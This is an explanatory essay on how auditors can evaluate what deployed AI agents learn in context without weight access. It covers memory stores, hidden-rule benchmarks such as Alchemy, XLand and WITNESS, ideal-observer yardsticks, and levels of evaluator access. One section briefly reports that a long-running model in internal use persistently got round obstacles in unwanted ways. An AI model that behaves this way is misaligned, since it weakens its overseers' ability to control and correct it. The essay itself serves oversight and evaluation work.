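# Evaluating what a deployed agent has learned in context without access to its weights

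## What it means to learn in context, and what an outside evaluator can see

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, produces an action (a command, a search, or a message to a customer), reads the result, and repeats. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, normally stay fixed once the developer releases it. Yet an agent's behaviour can change a good deal over a week of work. It may stop looking up things it has already found, or keep following a preference that a user mentioned once. A change in behaviour that comes from the model's input, while its weights stay the same, is called *in-context learning*.

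Two bodies of work bear on how to evaluate what an agent has learned in context. One consists of experiments with a *hidden rule*, a fact that governs a task or series of tasks and that the experimenter knows but never states to the agent. Because she knows the rule, the experimenter can measure how quickly the agent's behaviour comes to fit it. The other concerns agents already in use, where nobody wrote the rule down beforehand. An auditor, regulator or customer may want to know what a particular agent has inferred since its release, but can rarely inspect its weights. Whether they can find out anyway depends on what they want to establish and how much they can see.

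### Where the learning goes

*Effective context engineering for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2025) defines context as the set of tokens (words and fragments of words) included when sampling from a model. Context includes instructions, past actions, tool output and documents. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as a policy π_θ(· | c), which gives a probability for each possible next output when the weights are θ and the context is c. For a given architecture, experience can therefore change what the agent does only by changing θ or c.

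The context is finite and usually ends with the session. To keep information longer, an agent needs its *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its observations, tools, memory and action format. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that lets a model save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt. An agent's *memory store* is the text or data it saves and reads back in later sessions, and may be just a folder of files.

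Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave such a store to an agent that handles requests from simulated bank customers. After each request, the agent receives a verdict of success or failure and, in one version of the experiment, the correct sequence of actions if it failed. It then writes a single rule of the form "when this situation arises, do that". On later attempts it can search the store, and whatever the search returns enters the context. With Mistral Large as the model, verdicts alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without the store, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for the company that makes the memory system, so an independent check on the size of the gain would be useful. They also swapped stores between Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, and each model did better with the other's notes than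 with none. This suggests that at least some of what each model had learned was stored as plain text outside its weights, where a different model could use it.

A note in the memory store affects an agent's behaviour only when it is loaded into the context. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries before each task. The right rule was available on 154 occasions and reached the agent on 40 of them. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on its weights, its present context and a memory store whose entries are sometimes loaded into that context. Only the weights stay fixed during deployment.

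Learning in context can greatly improve an agent's performance. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, through 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the agent could learn anything from it. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time with no carry-over between tasks, and 49.4% of the time with the best version of a harness that replayed earlier attempts into the context.

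### Weight updates and meta-learning

Learning in context differs from training in that the model's weights do not change. *Memento-Skills* (2026) separates pre-training and fine-tuning, which change the model's parameters, from learning at deployment, where the parameters stay frozen and experience accumulates in an external memory. The two kinds of learning can be combined. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added weight updates by reinforcement learning to their best context policy, mean success rose a little further, to 51.6%. Agents that retrain themselves during deployment raise separate problems, and what follows covers only agents whose weights stay fixed.

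*Meta-learning* is training a system on many related tasks so that it learns new tasks of the same kind quickly. This training changes the weights before the system meets a new task. In *Benchmarking General-Purpose In-Context Learning*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the next symbol in 500,000 generated sequences of meaningless symbols. Each sequence followed its own randomly drawn "language", in which the last few symbols set the odds of the next, so memorising any one language was of little use. The trained network's predictions improved as it read further into a new sequence, even when the language was more complex than any in training. Its predictions also improved as it read English books, although it had never trained on natural language. The researchers suspect it picked up only short, frequent patterns in the English text. Training over the 500,000 sequences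 is the *outer loop*, and adapting to one new sequence with the weights fixed is the *inner loop*.

Language models get their outer loop, the training that teaches them to learn in context, more or less by accident. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that any body of sequences in which earlier material helps to predict later material will produce some in-context learning, and ordinary text is full of such sequences. The paper also cites evidence that models sometimes do well on a task even when the examples in the prompt have random answers. This suggests that the model used the examples to recognise a task it had learned in training and learned nothing new from them. An experimenter who wants to see learning therefore does best to use a rule that could not have appeared in training.

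### A guessing game

A simple game has such a rule. An agent has to guess a whole number from 1 to 1,000. After each guess it hears whether the target is higher or lower, until it hits. It then plays again, ten games in all, with the record of earlier games still in its context. Nobody tells the agent that the target is always 137 or 793. (The game comes from Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, who use it as an illustration.)

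In the first game, the sensible method is to start near 500 and keep halving the range, which finds any number in ten guesses or fewer. After a few games, the same two numbers have kept coming up, so it is better to try one and then the other. In the illustration, the agent needs nine turns in the first game and one in the tenth, with the same weights throughout. The repeated numbers clearly support the two-number rule, but how strongly they do so in a given run of games has to be calculated.

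### Three claims that sound alike

A report that this agent "has learned the pattern" might mean that its performance improved, that it holds the rule R (the target is always 137 or 793), or that it will act on R in a new situation. Each of these can be true while the next is false.

An agent's scores can improve without it holding the hidden rule R. An agent that opens every game with the number that won the last one, and goes back to halving if that fails, will need fewer guesses on average because targets often repeat. But after a run of 137s, it would search for 793 from scratch, as if any number were possible. Another agent might waste guesses in the first two games because it misreads the replies, then score better once it reads them correctly.

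A control removes some of these doubts. Lorica points out that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them, and recommends comparing it with an identical agent whose memory is wiped between tasks. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report on the study, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 on a set of database questions with memory and 0.655 without. A gap like that is good evidence that experience helped, but it doesn't show what the agent learned. In the bank experiment, the agent met the same 97 tasks four times each, so its success rate could have risen because it stored the answers, not because it learned a general rule. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that their agents made fewer lookups, which is consistent with reusing knowledge, but also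 that they often skipped inspecting and checking the current task.

An agent holds R, in the sense used here, if R is available somewhere in its present state, so that its output on at least some question or task would reflect R. Predicting that the agent will act on R in a new situation takes further evidence, because that is a prediction about its output on one particular task. For example, an agent asked which numbers have come up might answer "137 and 793, every time", and then open the next game at 500. Mittal and colleagues recorded similar behavior in a variant of the game, when Gemini 2.5 Flash remarked that all the earlier targets had been low and then started from the middle of the range anyway.

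R may also not apply in new situations. If the range grows to 10,000, it is unclear whether the agent should still try 137 first. If a different player chooses the numbers, it probably shouldn't, or at least not for long, and an agent that kept doing so would be applying R where it doesn't hold. An evaluator who has watched only ten games of the old kind hasn't seen what the agent does in the new kind. Similarly, *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) argues that when systems do update their weights at deployment, an update should be judged by whether it changes later behaviour in the way the claimed use requires, which a better local score does not establish.

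A flat score also doesn't show that the agent has learned nothing. If its context first makes R clear at the end of the tenth game, the agent has learned R but has had no chance to use it to improve its score.

### What an evaluator can see

Writers on external access usually classify it by how far into the model an evaluator can reach. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) has three levels: black-box, grey-box (limited internals, such as output probabilities) and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers logs, documentation and training data. The division below gives logs a more prominent place because they contain most of what an agent learns from in context.

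| Access | What the evaluator can do | In the guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs, nothing more | Play further games with the agent, count its guesses, ask it which numbers come up |
| Record | Also read transcripts, tool logs and the memory store | See which targets the agent met, find the game in which its opening guess changed, look for a note that states R |
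| Replay | Also restore the agent's saved context and continue it with different inputs | Restart many times from the end of game six, with a wider range or with the 793 games cut out, and compare opening guesses |
| White-box | Inspect the model's weights and internal activations | Look for traces of 137 and 793 in the activations just before the opening guess |

Black-box access to the agent differs from black-box access to the model. Anyone who queries the same model through a public interface gets a fresh copy, which has played no games and will start near 500. Each question put to the agent itself is added to its context, so asking "Do only two numbers ever come up?" may teach it R. With replay access, the evaluator can avoid this by asking a *branched question*, which goes to a copy of the agent's context while the original run continues unaffected.

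White-box access is less useful here than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. The weights are the same after the tenth game as before the first, so an evaluator who had them but had no transcript or saved activations from the run could study how the model learns in general but could not tell what this agent had learned.

More importantly in practice, an evaluator who lacks the weights may still have the transcript. Developers guard weights closely, but whoever deployed an agent often holds the record of its work. In Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, the deployer stores the memory data on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export, with an audit log that traces each one to an agent and a session. A bank that runs such an agent could give an auditor all of these records without Anthropic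 having to disclose anything. It could often offer replay as well, if it has kept the full context and the same version of the model is still available.

Transcripts and replays both have limits. A transcript may omit the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, since black-box evaluators only sometimes have access to it. A replayed run may depart from the original. OpenAI replayed some of its own agents' misbehaviour to test new safeguards, and notes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the same action need not recur, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. One replay is therefore weak evidence, and an evaluator needs enough of them to estimate how often a behaviour appears.

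### Why testing before release does not cover it

The same OpenAI report explains why the question has become pressing for agents that work over long periods. During limited internal use, a model built to run autonomously for very long stretches behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The episode is indirect evidence about in-context learning, because the report mostly describes persistence in getting round obstacles and does not trace the failures to rules the model learned while working. OpenAI did find, however, that its models grew worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

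A test before release examines the weights together with contexts that the testers supply. It cannot cover the context and memory store that the agent will have in its third month of deployment, because they do not exist yet. In Anthropic's memory study, as IT之家 reports it, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. In runs that kept the faulty note, the agent went back and forth and never reached its destination. After a review between sessions compared the note with the original log and corrected it, the agent reached the next city. Testers can measure before release how often a model writes bad notes and how readily it corrects them, but they cannot inspect the notes it will write afterward.

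## Hidden-rule tasks for reinforcement-learning agents

Much of the method for measuring in-context learning comes from work on *reinforcement-learning agents*, neural networks that adjust their weights through trial and error to earn more reward. A hidden-rule test is divided into *episodes*, each containing several *trials*. The rule stays the same within an episode and changes between episodes. Researchers train the agent over many episodes, then freeze its weights and see whether it still improves from trial to trial. In the guessing game, one game is a trial and the series of ten is an episode.

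### Why the rule has to change

If the targets were 137 and 793 in every training episode, the agent would learn those numbers in training and guess one of them first in its first test game. It would score very well without learning anything during the test. If a program instead draws a new pair for each episode, the weights cannot contain the answer, and the agent can find the current pair only from the results of its own guesses.

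*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes this set-up in general form. A program draws a hidden parameter θ from a distribution p(θ) and keeps it fixed for the episode. The next state depends on the current state, the agent's action and θ. The agent never sees θ, but its history h of states and actions carries information about it, and Bayes' rule uses that history to give a probability p(θ | h) for each possible value of θ.

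Some things also have to stay the same across episodes. If every episode had unrelated laws, training on a million of them wouldn't prepare the agent for the next. In the guessing game, the range, the "higher" and "lower" replies and the number of targets could all stay fixed. The agent would learn these constants through meta-learning during training, and would then only have to learn in context which two numbers are the targets.

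Psychologists used this design long before computer scientists did. In 1949 Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which always hid food. With practice, the monkeys learned to choose correctly from the second trial of a new problem, an ability Harlow called a learning set. In Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task (1960), people knew that 2-4-6 fitted a rule and had to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was "ascending numbers", but many people announced something narrower, such as "going up by two", after testing only triples that fitted their guess. An agent that chooses its own actions can also miss a simple rule if it chooses its evidence badly.

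### Alchemy

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) presents a video game built at DeepMind around a hidden rule. Each episode has ten trials, and each trial begins with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. The stones vary in size, colour and shape, and each displays its value: −3, −1, +1 or +15. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The agent earns a stone's value by dropping the stone into the cauldron before the trial ends.

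The hidden rule is the *chemistry*, which determines what each potion does to each stone. It has the form of a cube in which each corner is one possible kind of stone, with three coordinates, each −1 or +1. The corner (1, 1, 1) is worth 15 points, and every other corner is worth the sum of its coordinates. A potion moves a stone along one edge, for example by changing the second coordinate from −1 to +1. The agent sees only the stones' looks and the potions' colours, so it has to work out how these relate to the cube.

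According to the appendix to *Alchemy*, the program draws a chemistry by picking which edges of the cube exist (109 possible arrangements), which pair of potions acts along each axis (6 ways), and in which directions the potions act (8 ways). It also picks how the cube's corners correspond to stone appearances (8 reflections and 4 rotations). Multiplying these gives 167,424 possible chemistries.

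Other features hold in every episode. The six potion colours form three fixed pairs with opposite effects, so whatever red does in a given chemistry, green does the reverse. An agent that has learned this can test red and skip green. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), which uses Alchemy data to train transformers, makes the same point that a model cannot solve the task by memorising the transitions of particular chemistries and has to exploit the structure they share.

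An agent may have already met a freshly drawn rule in training. One version of Wang and colleagues' agent trained on a billion episodes, so each of the 167,424 chemistries would have come up about 6,000 times on average. The test still measures learning, because the agent cannot know which chemistry it faces until it has tried some potions. Testing how it would cope with a chemistry absent from training requires *held-out* rules, which the experimenter reserves for the test.

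### The ideal observer

Because Wang and colleagues knew exactly how the program draws a chemistry, they could compute how well a nearly perfect learner would do. Their *ideal observer* starts with every possible chemistry and its probability. Potions always act the same way within an episode, so each result rules out the chemistries inconsistent with it. Before each move, the observer searches the available actions and their possible outcomes to find the move with the highest expected reward by the end of the trial.

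The trained agents' scores can be compared with those of two other artificial players. The *oracle* knows the chemistry from the start. The *random heuristic* dips a randomly chosen stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15 points, banks it and moves on to another. The trained agents are VMPO, which uses a transformer, and IMPALA, which uses an older kind of recurrent network. Each player's score is an average over 1,000 episodes, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

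| Player | Score per episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |

The ideal observer plans only to the end of the current trial, because planning over a whole episode would take too much computation. A better learner could therefore exist, but it could score at most 4.1 points higher on average, which is the oracle's lead, because no learner can beat the oracle on average. The small gap also means that a good learner can discover the chemistry while losing few points.

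Among the trained agents, VMPO closed about 8% of the gap between the random heuristic's score and the ideal observer's, and IMPALA scored below the heuristic. In theory, enough meta-training should bring an agent close to the ideal observer, so Wang and colleagues investigated why these agents fell short.

### Diagnosing the failure

VMPO scored no better when Wang and colleagues trained it on a symbolic version of the game, which lists the features of every stone and potion and lets the agent select a stone and potion to combine directly. They used this version to check whether the agent had learned the chemistry but had trouble seeing the stones or moving its hand.

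The researchers then counted the potions used. The ideal observer uses fewer in the tenth trial than in the first because it no longer needs to experiment, but VMPO's use did not fall. When the researchers calculated which chemistries were still possible given the results of VMPO's actions, they found that the agent had effectively revealed the chemistry by dipping stones more or less at random, but then made no use of the information. An agent's transcript may therefore contain all the evidence needed to work out a rule even though the agent has not worked it out.

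To test for the knowledge that potions come in opposite pairs, Wang and colleagues wrote two simple artificial players that differed only in whether they had it. The player without this knowledge was better at predicting VMPO's moves. The other player better predicted the moves of the ideal observer, as expected.

Finally, the researchers gave VMPO the information it seemed to lack. With the true chemistry as an extra input, its score in the symbolic game rose almost to the ideal observer's. It also did far better when given instead a list of the chemistries still consistent with the episode so far, and it now used fewer potions in the last trial than in the first. So VMPO could act on the chemistry when given it, but failed to infer it from experience. This is good evidence because changing the suspected cause also changed the behaviour.

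The agent failed because of how Wang and colleagues had trained it, and its network was capable of more. When they also trained VMPO to predict simple facts, such as how many stones of each kind were on the table, its score in the symbolic game approached the ideal observer's, even though it received no extra information during the test.

### The adaptive agent in XLand

Two years later, another DeepMind team trained an agent that clearly did learn within an episode. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), which acts in a simulated 3D world called XLand. Its tasks contain *production rules*, partly inspired by Alchemy, that make certain objects vanish and others appear when a condition holds, such as two objects touching. The agent sees its goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden.

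In one task, the agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, while another destroys the objects needed to make it. An agent that triggers the wrong rule may no longer be able to reach the goal in that trial. The world resets before the next trial, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can avoid the same mistake.

During training, AdA had between one and six trials at each task. It trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, and an automatic curriculum favoured tasks at the edge of its ability. Bauer and colleagues then froze the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks whose combinations of goal and production rules were not in the training set.

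AdA is told how many trials it will get, which complicates the measurement. If it has eight trials, it may be sensible to spend the first one exploring and accept a low score, so comparing the first trial with the eighth could exaggerate how much the agent had learned. Bauer and colleagues instead ran separate episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials and compared the scores in the last trial of each, when exploring can't help in a later trial.

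More trials led to a higher final score on over 80% of the tasks, with the biggest improvement between one trial and two. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13, but those trained on up to 24 improved for longer, especially with a longer memory. A short test could therefore miss the point at which an agent stops learning.

The team also compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 hand-designed tasks, after the players had practised on 23 others. Because people remember tasks they have already tried, each player attempted each task only once, with a set number of trials. Humans and AdA improved at similar rates. The comparison is rough because the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Humans solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another.

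AdA's results show that it learns in context, but not how close it comes to the best possible learner. Bauer and colleagues divided each score by what AdA earned after further training on the test tasks. That is a useful target, but AdA can exceed it, and nobody has calculated what an ideal observer would score. The calculation used for Alchemy would be far harder here because there are at least 10^40 possible tasks.

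DeepMind did not release XLand, and a single training run of AdA took five weeks, according to *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023). They built an open version on a flat grid that runs much faster, with sets of up to three million ready-made combinations of rules and goals. In their experiments, both the rules and the goal are hidden, so the agent has to learn what to do from its rewards.

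Nikulin and colleagues also designed the tasks to keep an agent from succeeding by trying everything. Some rules turn a needed object into a useless one, and there is only one of each object, so triggering such a rule makes the trial unwinnable. The time limit is also too short for brute-force search in every trial, so an agent has to remember what it has found. Their first baseline agents struggled even with the least varied tasks, particularly when the tasks were new.

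### Measuring what the agent learned

Let s_k be the agent's average score in trial k of an episode with K trials, and let s*_k be the ideal observer's. Three measures follow:

- The *adaptation curve* is the series s_1, s_2, …, s_K, which shows when the agent improves.
- The *gain* is s_K − s_1, the improvement from the first trial to the last.
- The *regret* is the sum of s*_k − s_k over all trials, the total reward lost relative to the ideal observer.

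VMPO's regret in Alchemy was 128.2 points per episode. *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* (2021), a follow-up study using symbolic Alchemy, kept both the ideal observer and the random heuristic for comparison. Both are useful because regret alone does not show whether an agent did better than chance.

A small gain can mean that the agent learned nothing or that it had little left to learn. Wang and colleagues found that VMPO's potion use did not fall between the first and last trials, whether or not they gave it the true chemistry. The informed agent had no need to experiment from the start. This is a *ceiling effect*, in which an agent that starts near the best possible performance has little room to improve.

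The best achievable score may also be lower than it looks. Three stones worth 15 points each, over ten trials, would total 450 points, but the oracle averages only 288.5 because the available stones and potions often don't allow the top value. An evaluator who took 450 as the maximum would wrongly conclude that even the oracle had much left to learn.

A *floor effect* occurs when a task is so hard that an agent fails whether or not it has learned the rule. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) provides an example. The agent faces a row of 32 cells, each containing 0 or 1, and has 32 steps to turn them all to 0. At each step it flips one cell, and a hidden rule then rewrites every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Pan trained agents on some of the 256 possible rules and tested them on 30 others.

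The seven kinds of trained agent succeeded in 6.2% to 8.2% of episodes with the training rules, and in 3.6% to 5.6% with the held-out rules. Each drop was less than three percentage points, but that was 30% to 42% of the agent's successes. Pan also tested a player that explicitly tracks the probability of each rule, much as an ideal observer does. Its success rate fell from 27.3% to 20.2%, a larger drop in points (7.1) but a smaller proportion of its successes (26%). When an agent rarely succeeds even with the training rules, the drop in points is a poor guide to how badly it copes with new ones.

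It is also hard to tell how much of the failure in TAPE comes from not learning the rule. In a separate experiment, Pan trained agents on one rule at a time, so they had nothing to infer during the test. These agents succeeded almost every time on two of the six rules and never on the two chaotic ones, which produce irregular patterns. Of the 30 held-out rules in the main test, 22 are chaotic, so part of the drop may reflect harder rules. A 16-cell version avoids some of this difficulty, because Pan found that every rule in that version can be solved.

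To address the floor, Pan also reports how far the row is from the goal at the end. But for every trained agent in the main comparison, that distance equals one minus the success rate (for instance, a distance of 0.927 and a success rate of 0.073). A random row would have about half its cells wrong, so these figures probably do not measure distance. TAPE also left out agents with a long memory of the episode, which are best placed to learn a rule in context. It is more useful here as a lesson in test design than as evidence about what such agents can learn.

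### Calculating the guessing game

The guessing game is simple enough that we can work out what an ideal observer would do if it considered only two hypotheses. The "uniform" hypothesis is that every target is a fresh random number from 1 to 1,000. The "two numbers" hypothesis is that the program picks two different numbers at random before the first game, then tosses a coin to choose between them for each game.

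Suppose the first three targets are 137, 793 and 137. Under "uniform", the probability of exactly this series is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. Under "two numbers", the program picks one of 499,500 possible pairs, then chooses between its two numbers at random for each target, so the probability is 1/499,500 × 1/8, or about 250 in a billion. The evidence therefore favours "two numbers" by about 250 to 1.

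The observer's confidence should also depend on how plausible the rule was to begin with. Suppose one series in a hundred uses two numbers, so the initial odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 250 gives odds of about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 72%. The table shows the calculation game by game.

| Game | Target | Evidence for "two numbers" so far | Probability of "two numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 | 1 to 1 | 1% |
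| 2 | 793 | 1 to 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 137 | 250 to 1 | 72% |
| 4 | 137 or 793 | 125,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The second game counts slightly against the rule, because under "two numbers" there was an even chance that 137 would come up again, and it didn't. Each repeat after that multiplies the odds in favor of the rule by 500, because a particular number has a probability of one in two under the rule and one in a thousand under the other hypothesis.

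Halving the range takes about 9 guesses on average. A player that knows the two numbers needs an average of 1.5, since it takes one guess half the time and two the other half. If the rule is false, trying 137 and 793 first raises the average only to about 9.7 guesses, because the replies still narrow the range. Trying them first therefore reduces the expected number of guesses once the probability of "two numbers" exceeds roughly 8%. The ideal observer would keep halving in game three and open with one of the two numbers in game four.

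This gives a standard for real agents. An agent that keeps halving from game four to game ten wastes about 7.5 guesses per game, for a total regret of about 52 guesses, while one that switches in game six has a regret of about 15. However, the opening guess is only a coarse measure of belief, because a player that is 10% sure of the rule should open the same way as one that is 99.9% sure.

### What the yardstick needs

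The calculation required a list of possible rules and a probability for each, and changing either changes what counts as good play. If only one series in ten million used two numbers, the probability of the rule after the same four games would be 1.2%, and halving would still be the better strategy in game five. Whether an agent that keeps halving has failed to learn or has shown good judgement therefore depends on how probable the rule was before the first game, which cannot be determined from the agent's behaviour.

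More evidence soon makes up for a low starting probability. One further repeat would raise the 1.2% to 86%. But evidence cannot raise the probability of a rule that is missing from the list. If the targets strictly alternate, for example, the series 137, 793, 137 is four times as likely as under the coin toss, and the best opening in game four is 793. An evaluator who had not thought of alternation would see no reason to prefer 793 to 137, and could not credit an agent for spotting the pattern.

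In a generated task, the program that draws the rules supplies both the list of possible rules and their probabilities, though the calculation may still be too large to carry out. Elmoznino and colleagues note that listing the possibilities explicitly is difficult in rich environments whose structure is unknown, and deployment is such an environment. If a bank's agent starts asking one customer for extra documents, it may have inferred something about that customer, that branch or that type of loan. No program drew the rule, so the evaluator has to guess which rules were possible and how likely each one was.

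## Hidden-rule games for language-model agents

Wang and colleagues generated everything their Alchemy agents trained on, so they knew which rules the agents could have seen. Outsiders rarely know which rules a language model could have seen in training. A model that solves a puzzle quickly may have worked out the rule, read about it, or trained on a similar game. If it can run code, it can use a program to try solutions until the game accepts one. Its score also depends on the harness, which determines how it sees the game and how much of its earlier play stays in the context.

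Few games for language models come with a list of possible rules and their probabilities, so experimenters usually cannot calculate what an ideal observer would infer. They compare the models with human players instead.

### How WITNESS makes its rules

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of puzzle games that help to separate these explanations. The games resemble *The Witness*, a video game from 2016. On each level, the agent draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and a hidden rule determines which paths count as solutions. For example, the path may have to separate squares of different colours. The agent has four moves and two buttons, one to submit the path and one to restart the level. It knows what the buttons do but has to find out which direction each move goes in. When a path breaks the rule, the game rejects it and highlights the offending cells,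 so the agent can learn a lot about the rule from a well-chosen wrong path.

A pipeline of AI agents wrote most of the games. It turns a plain-language idea for a rule into a precise description, then into code. To catch errors, the pipeline writes two versions of the code independently and runs both on the possible paths across a set of test boards. If the versions disagree, it revises them for up to four rounds and discards the rule if that doesn't resolve the disagreement. For the remaining rules, it checks that removing the rule makes more paths valid, since otherwise the rule would have no effect. It also rejects rules that are too similar to earlier ones or that only limit the path's length.

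The pipeline screens levels in a similar way. It keeps a level only if the shortest solution takes at least five actions, simple greedy strategies never solve it, and random play solves it at most 0.4% of the time. It also lists wrong rules that a player might come to believe and, for each one, includes at least one level whose solution contradicts it. A player with a nearly correct rule should therefore eventually reach a level where that rule fails. Finally, a language model plays the finished game without help, to check that a player can learn the rule from the game alone.

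The pipeline rejected 97% of candidate levels and kept 760. It also rejected 5 of 42 candidate rules, mostly because models could not learn them. Dropping these rules probably inflates all the scores slightly.

Ning and colleagues released 22 games for training and 8 for validation, and kept 17 test games private. Each private game has 20 levels. The first five introduce the rule on small grids, and the rest use larger grids, where planning a valid path is the harder part.

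### Scoring against people

The score compares the agent's actions with the number that people needed. Let *a* be the agent's actions on a level, including failed attempts and restarts. Let *h* be the average for team members who solved the level without access to the rule. The level's score is:

min((*h*/*a*)², 1.15) if the agent solves the level, and 0 if it does not.

An agent that takes twice as many actions as people did therefore gets 0.25. The game's score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels solved. A run ends at the first level the agent fails. Over the first five levels, an agent that matches the human average on levels 1 to 3 and fails level 4 gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 out of 100. Ning and colleagues took this measure, *relative human action efficiency*, from the earlier benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

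Eighteen models played the private games, with five runs of each game. All the models used the same harness, which shows the board as text, lists recent attempts and stores rules the model has proposed, but does not let the model run code. The table gives results for eight of the models.

| Model | Score, first 5 levels | Score, all 20 levels | Levels solved (of 1,700) | Runs completed (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
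| Claude Fable 5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 414 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 405 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8 | 12.8 | 399 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 11.3 | 389 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.6 | 3.1 | 249 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0 | 3.4 | 262 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 | 0.5 | 112 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 44 | 0 |

Fable 5 had the best score on the first five levels. It solved 24% of all levels, counting the many it never reached as unsolved, and averaged 4.9 solved levels per run, about as many as the introductory set contains. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored lower on the early levels but completed ten runs, compared with two for Fable 5, so their ranking depends on how much of the game is scored.

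### Telling the agent the rule

A low score doesn't show why an agent failed. In a separate experiment, Ning and colleagues gave agents a *rule card* before play began, which stated the game's rules and controls. In other runs, the agent got a text of the same length that explained the controls and gave general advice, such as testing one thing at a time, but didn't reveal any rules. They used the first five levels of the eight public validation games, with five runs of each, and switched off the models' extended reasoning.

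| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on the 22 games | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |

With the card, Opus 5 solved every level in all 40 runs. It could evidently read the board, plan a path and carry it out, so most of the points it lost without the card came from not knowing the rules. General advice raised its score by only 3.7 points, which shows that the card did more than add text to the prompt.

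An agent that starts without the rule may still find it. With general advice, Opus 5 solved all five levels in 34 of 40 runs. Even if the other six runs had scored zero, they would explain at most 15 points of the 34-point gap in score between general advice and the rule card. The remaining points, at least 19, come from extra actions in runs that Opus 5 completed. Some of those actions were unavoidable, because any player has to explore to discover a hidden rule.

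Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, gained almost nothing from the card, so its low score without the card looks like a floor effect and is weak evidence that it cannot infer rules. After reinforcement learning on the 22 training games, it scored 47.7 with the card, although it often reached its output limit before giving a plan. The training clearly made it better at acting on a stated rule, which could also explain much of its higher score without the card. The higher score therefore does not show that it became better at finding rules.

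### Changing the harness

Ning and colleagues also ran four models on the private games in different harnesses. The scores are for the first five levels.

| Harness | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shared harness, raw grid | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Shared harness, text board | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Prime Agent | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 26.6 |

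Replacing the text board with a raw 64 × 64 grid changed only the format in which the model received the game. Opus 5 scored about the same, but Kimi K3 lost almost two-thirds of its score and fell behind Opus 4.8. The minimal harness removes the stored rules and other support as well as the text board, so its low scores do not show which of these mattered most.

Opus 5 scored 68.1 in Prime Agent, a harness in which the model can write and run code, more than double its score in the shared harness. The 68.1 comes from only two runs of each game, because Anthropic's content filter often blocked requests in Prime Agent. Prime Agent also differs from the shared harness in several other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of running code.

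Opus 5 had the same weights in every row, so its score describes the model together with its harness. A fair comparison between models therefore requires the same harness. Testing a model through a public interface may also underestimate the deployed agent, because an agent with better memory and tools may learn rules that the model failed to learn in the test.

### ARC-AGI-3

The harness has an even larger effect in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its games appear as 64 × 64 grids of colours and have up to seven actions. The agent has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as having 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for testing, and 55 private games for a competition.

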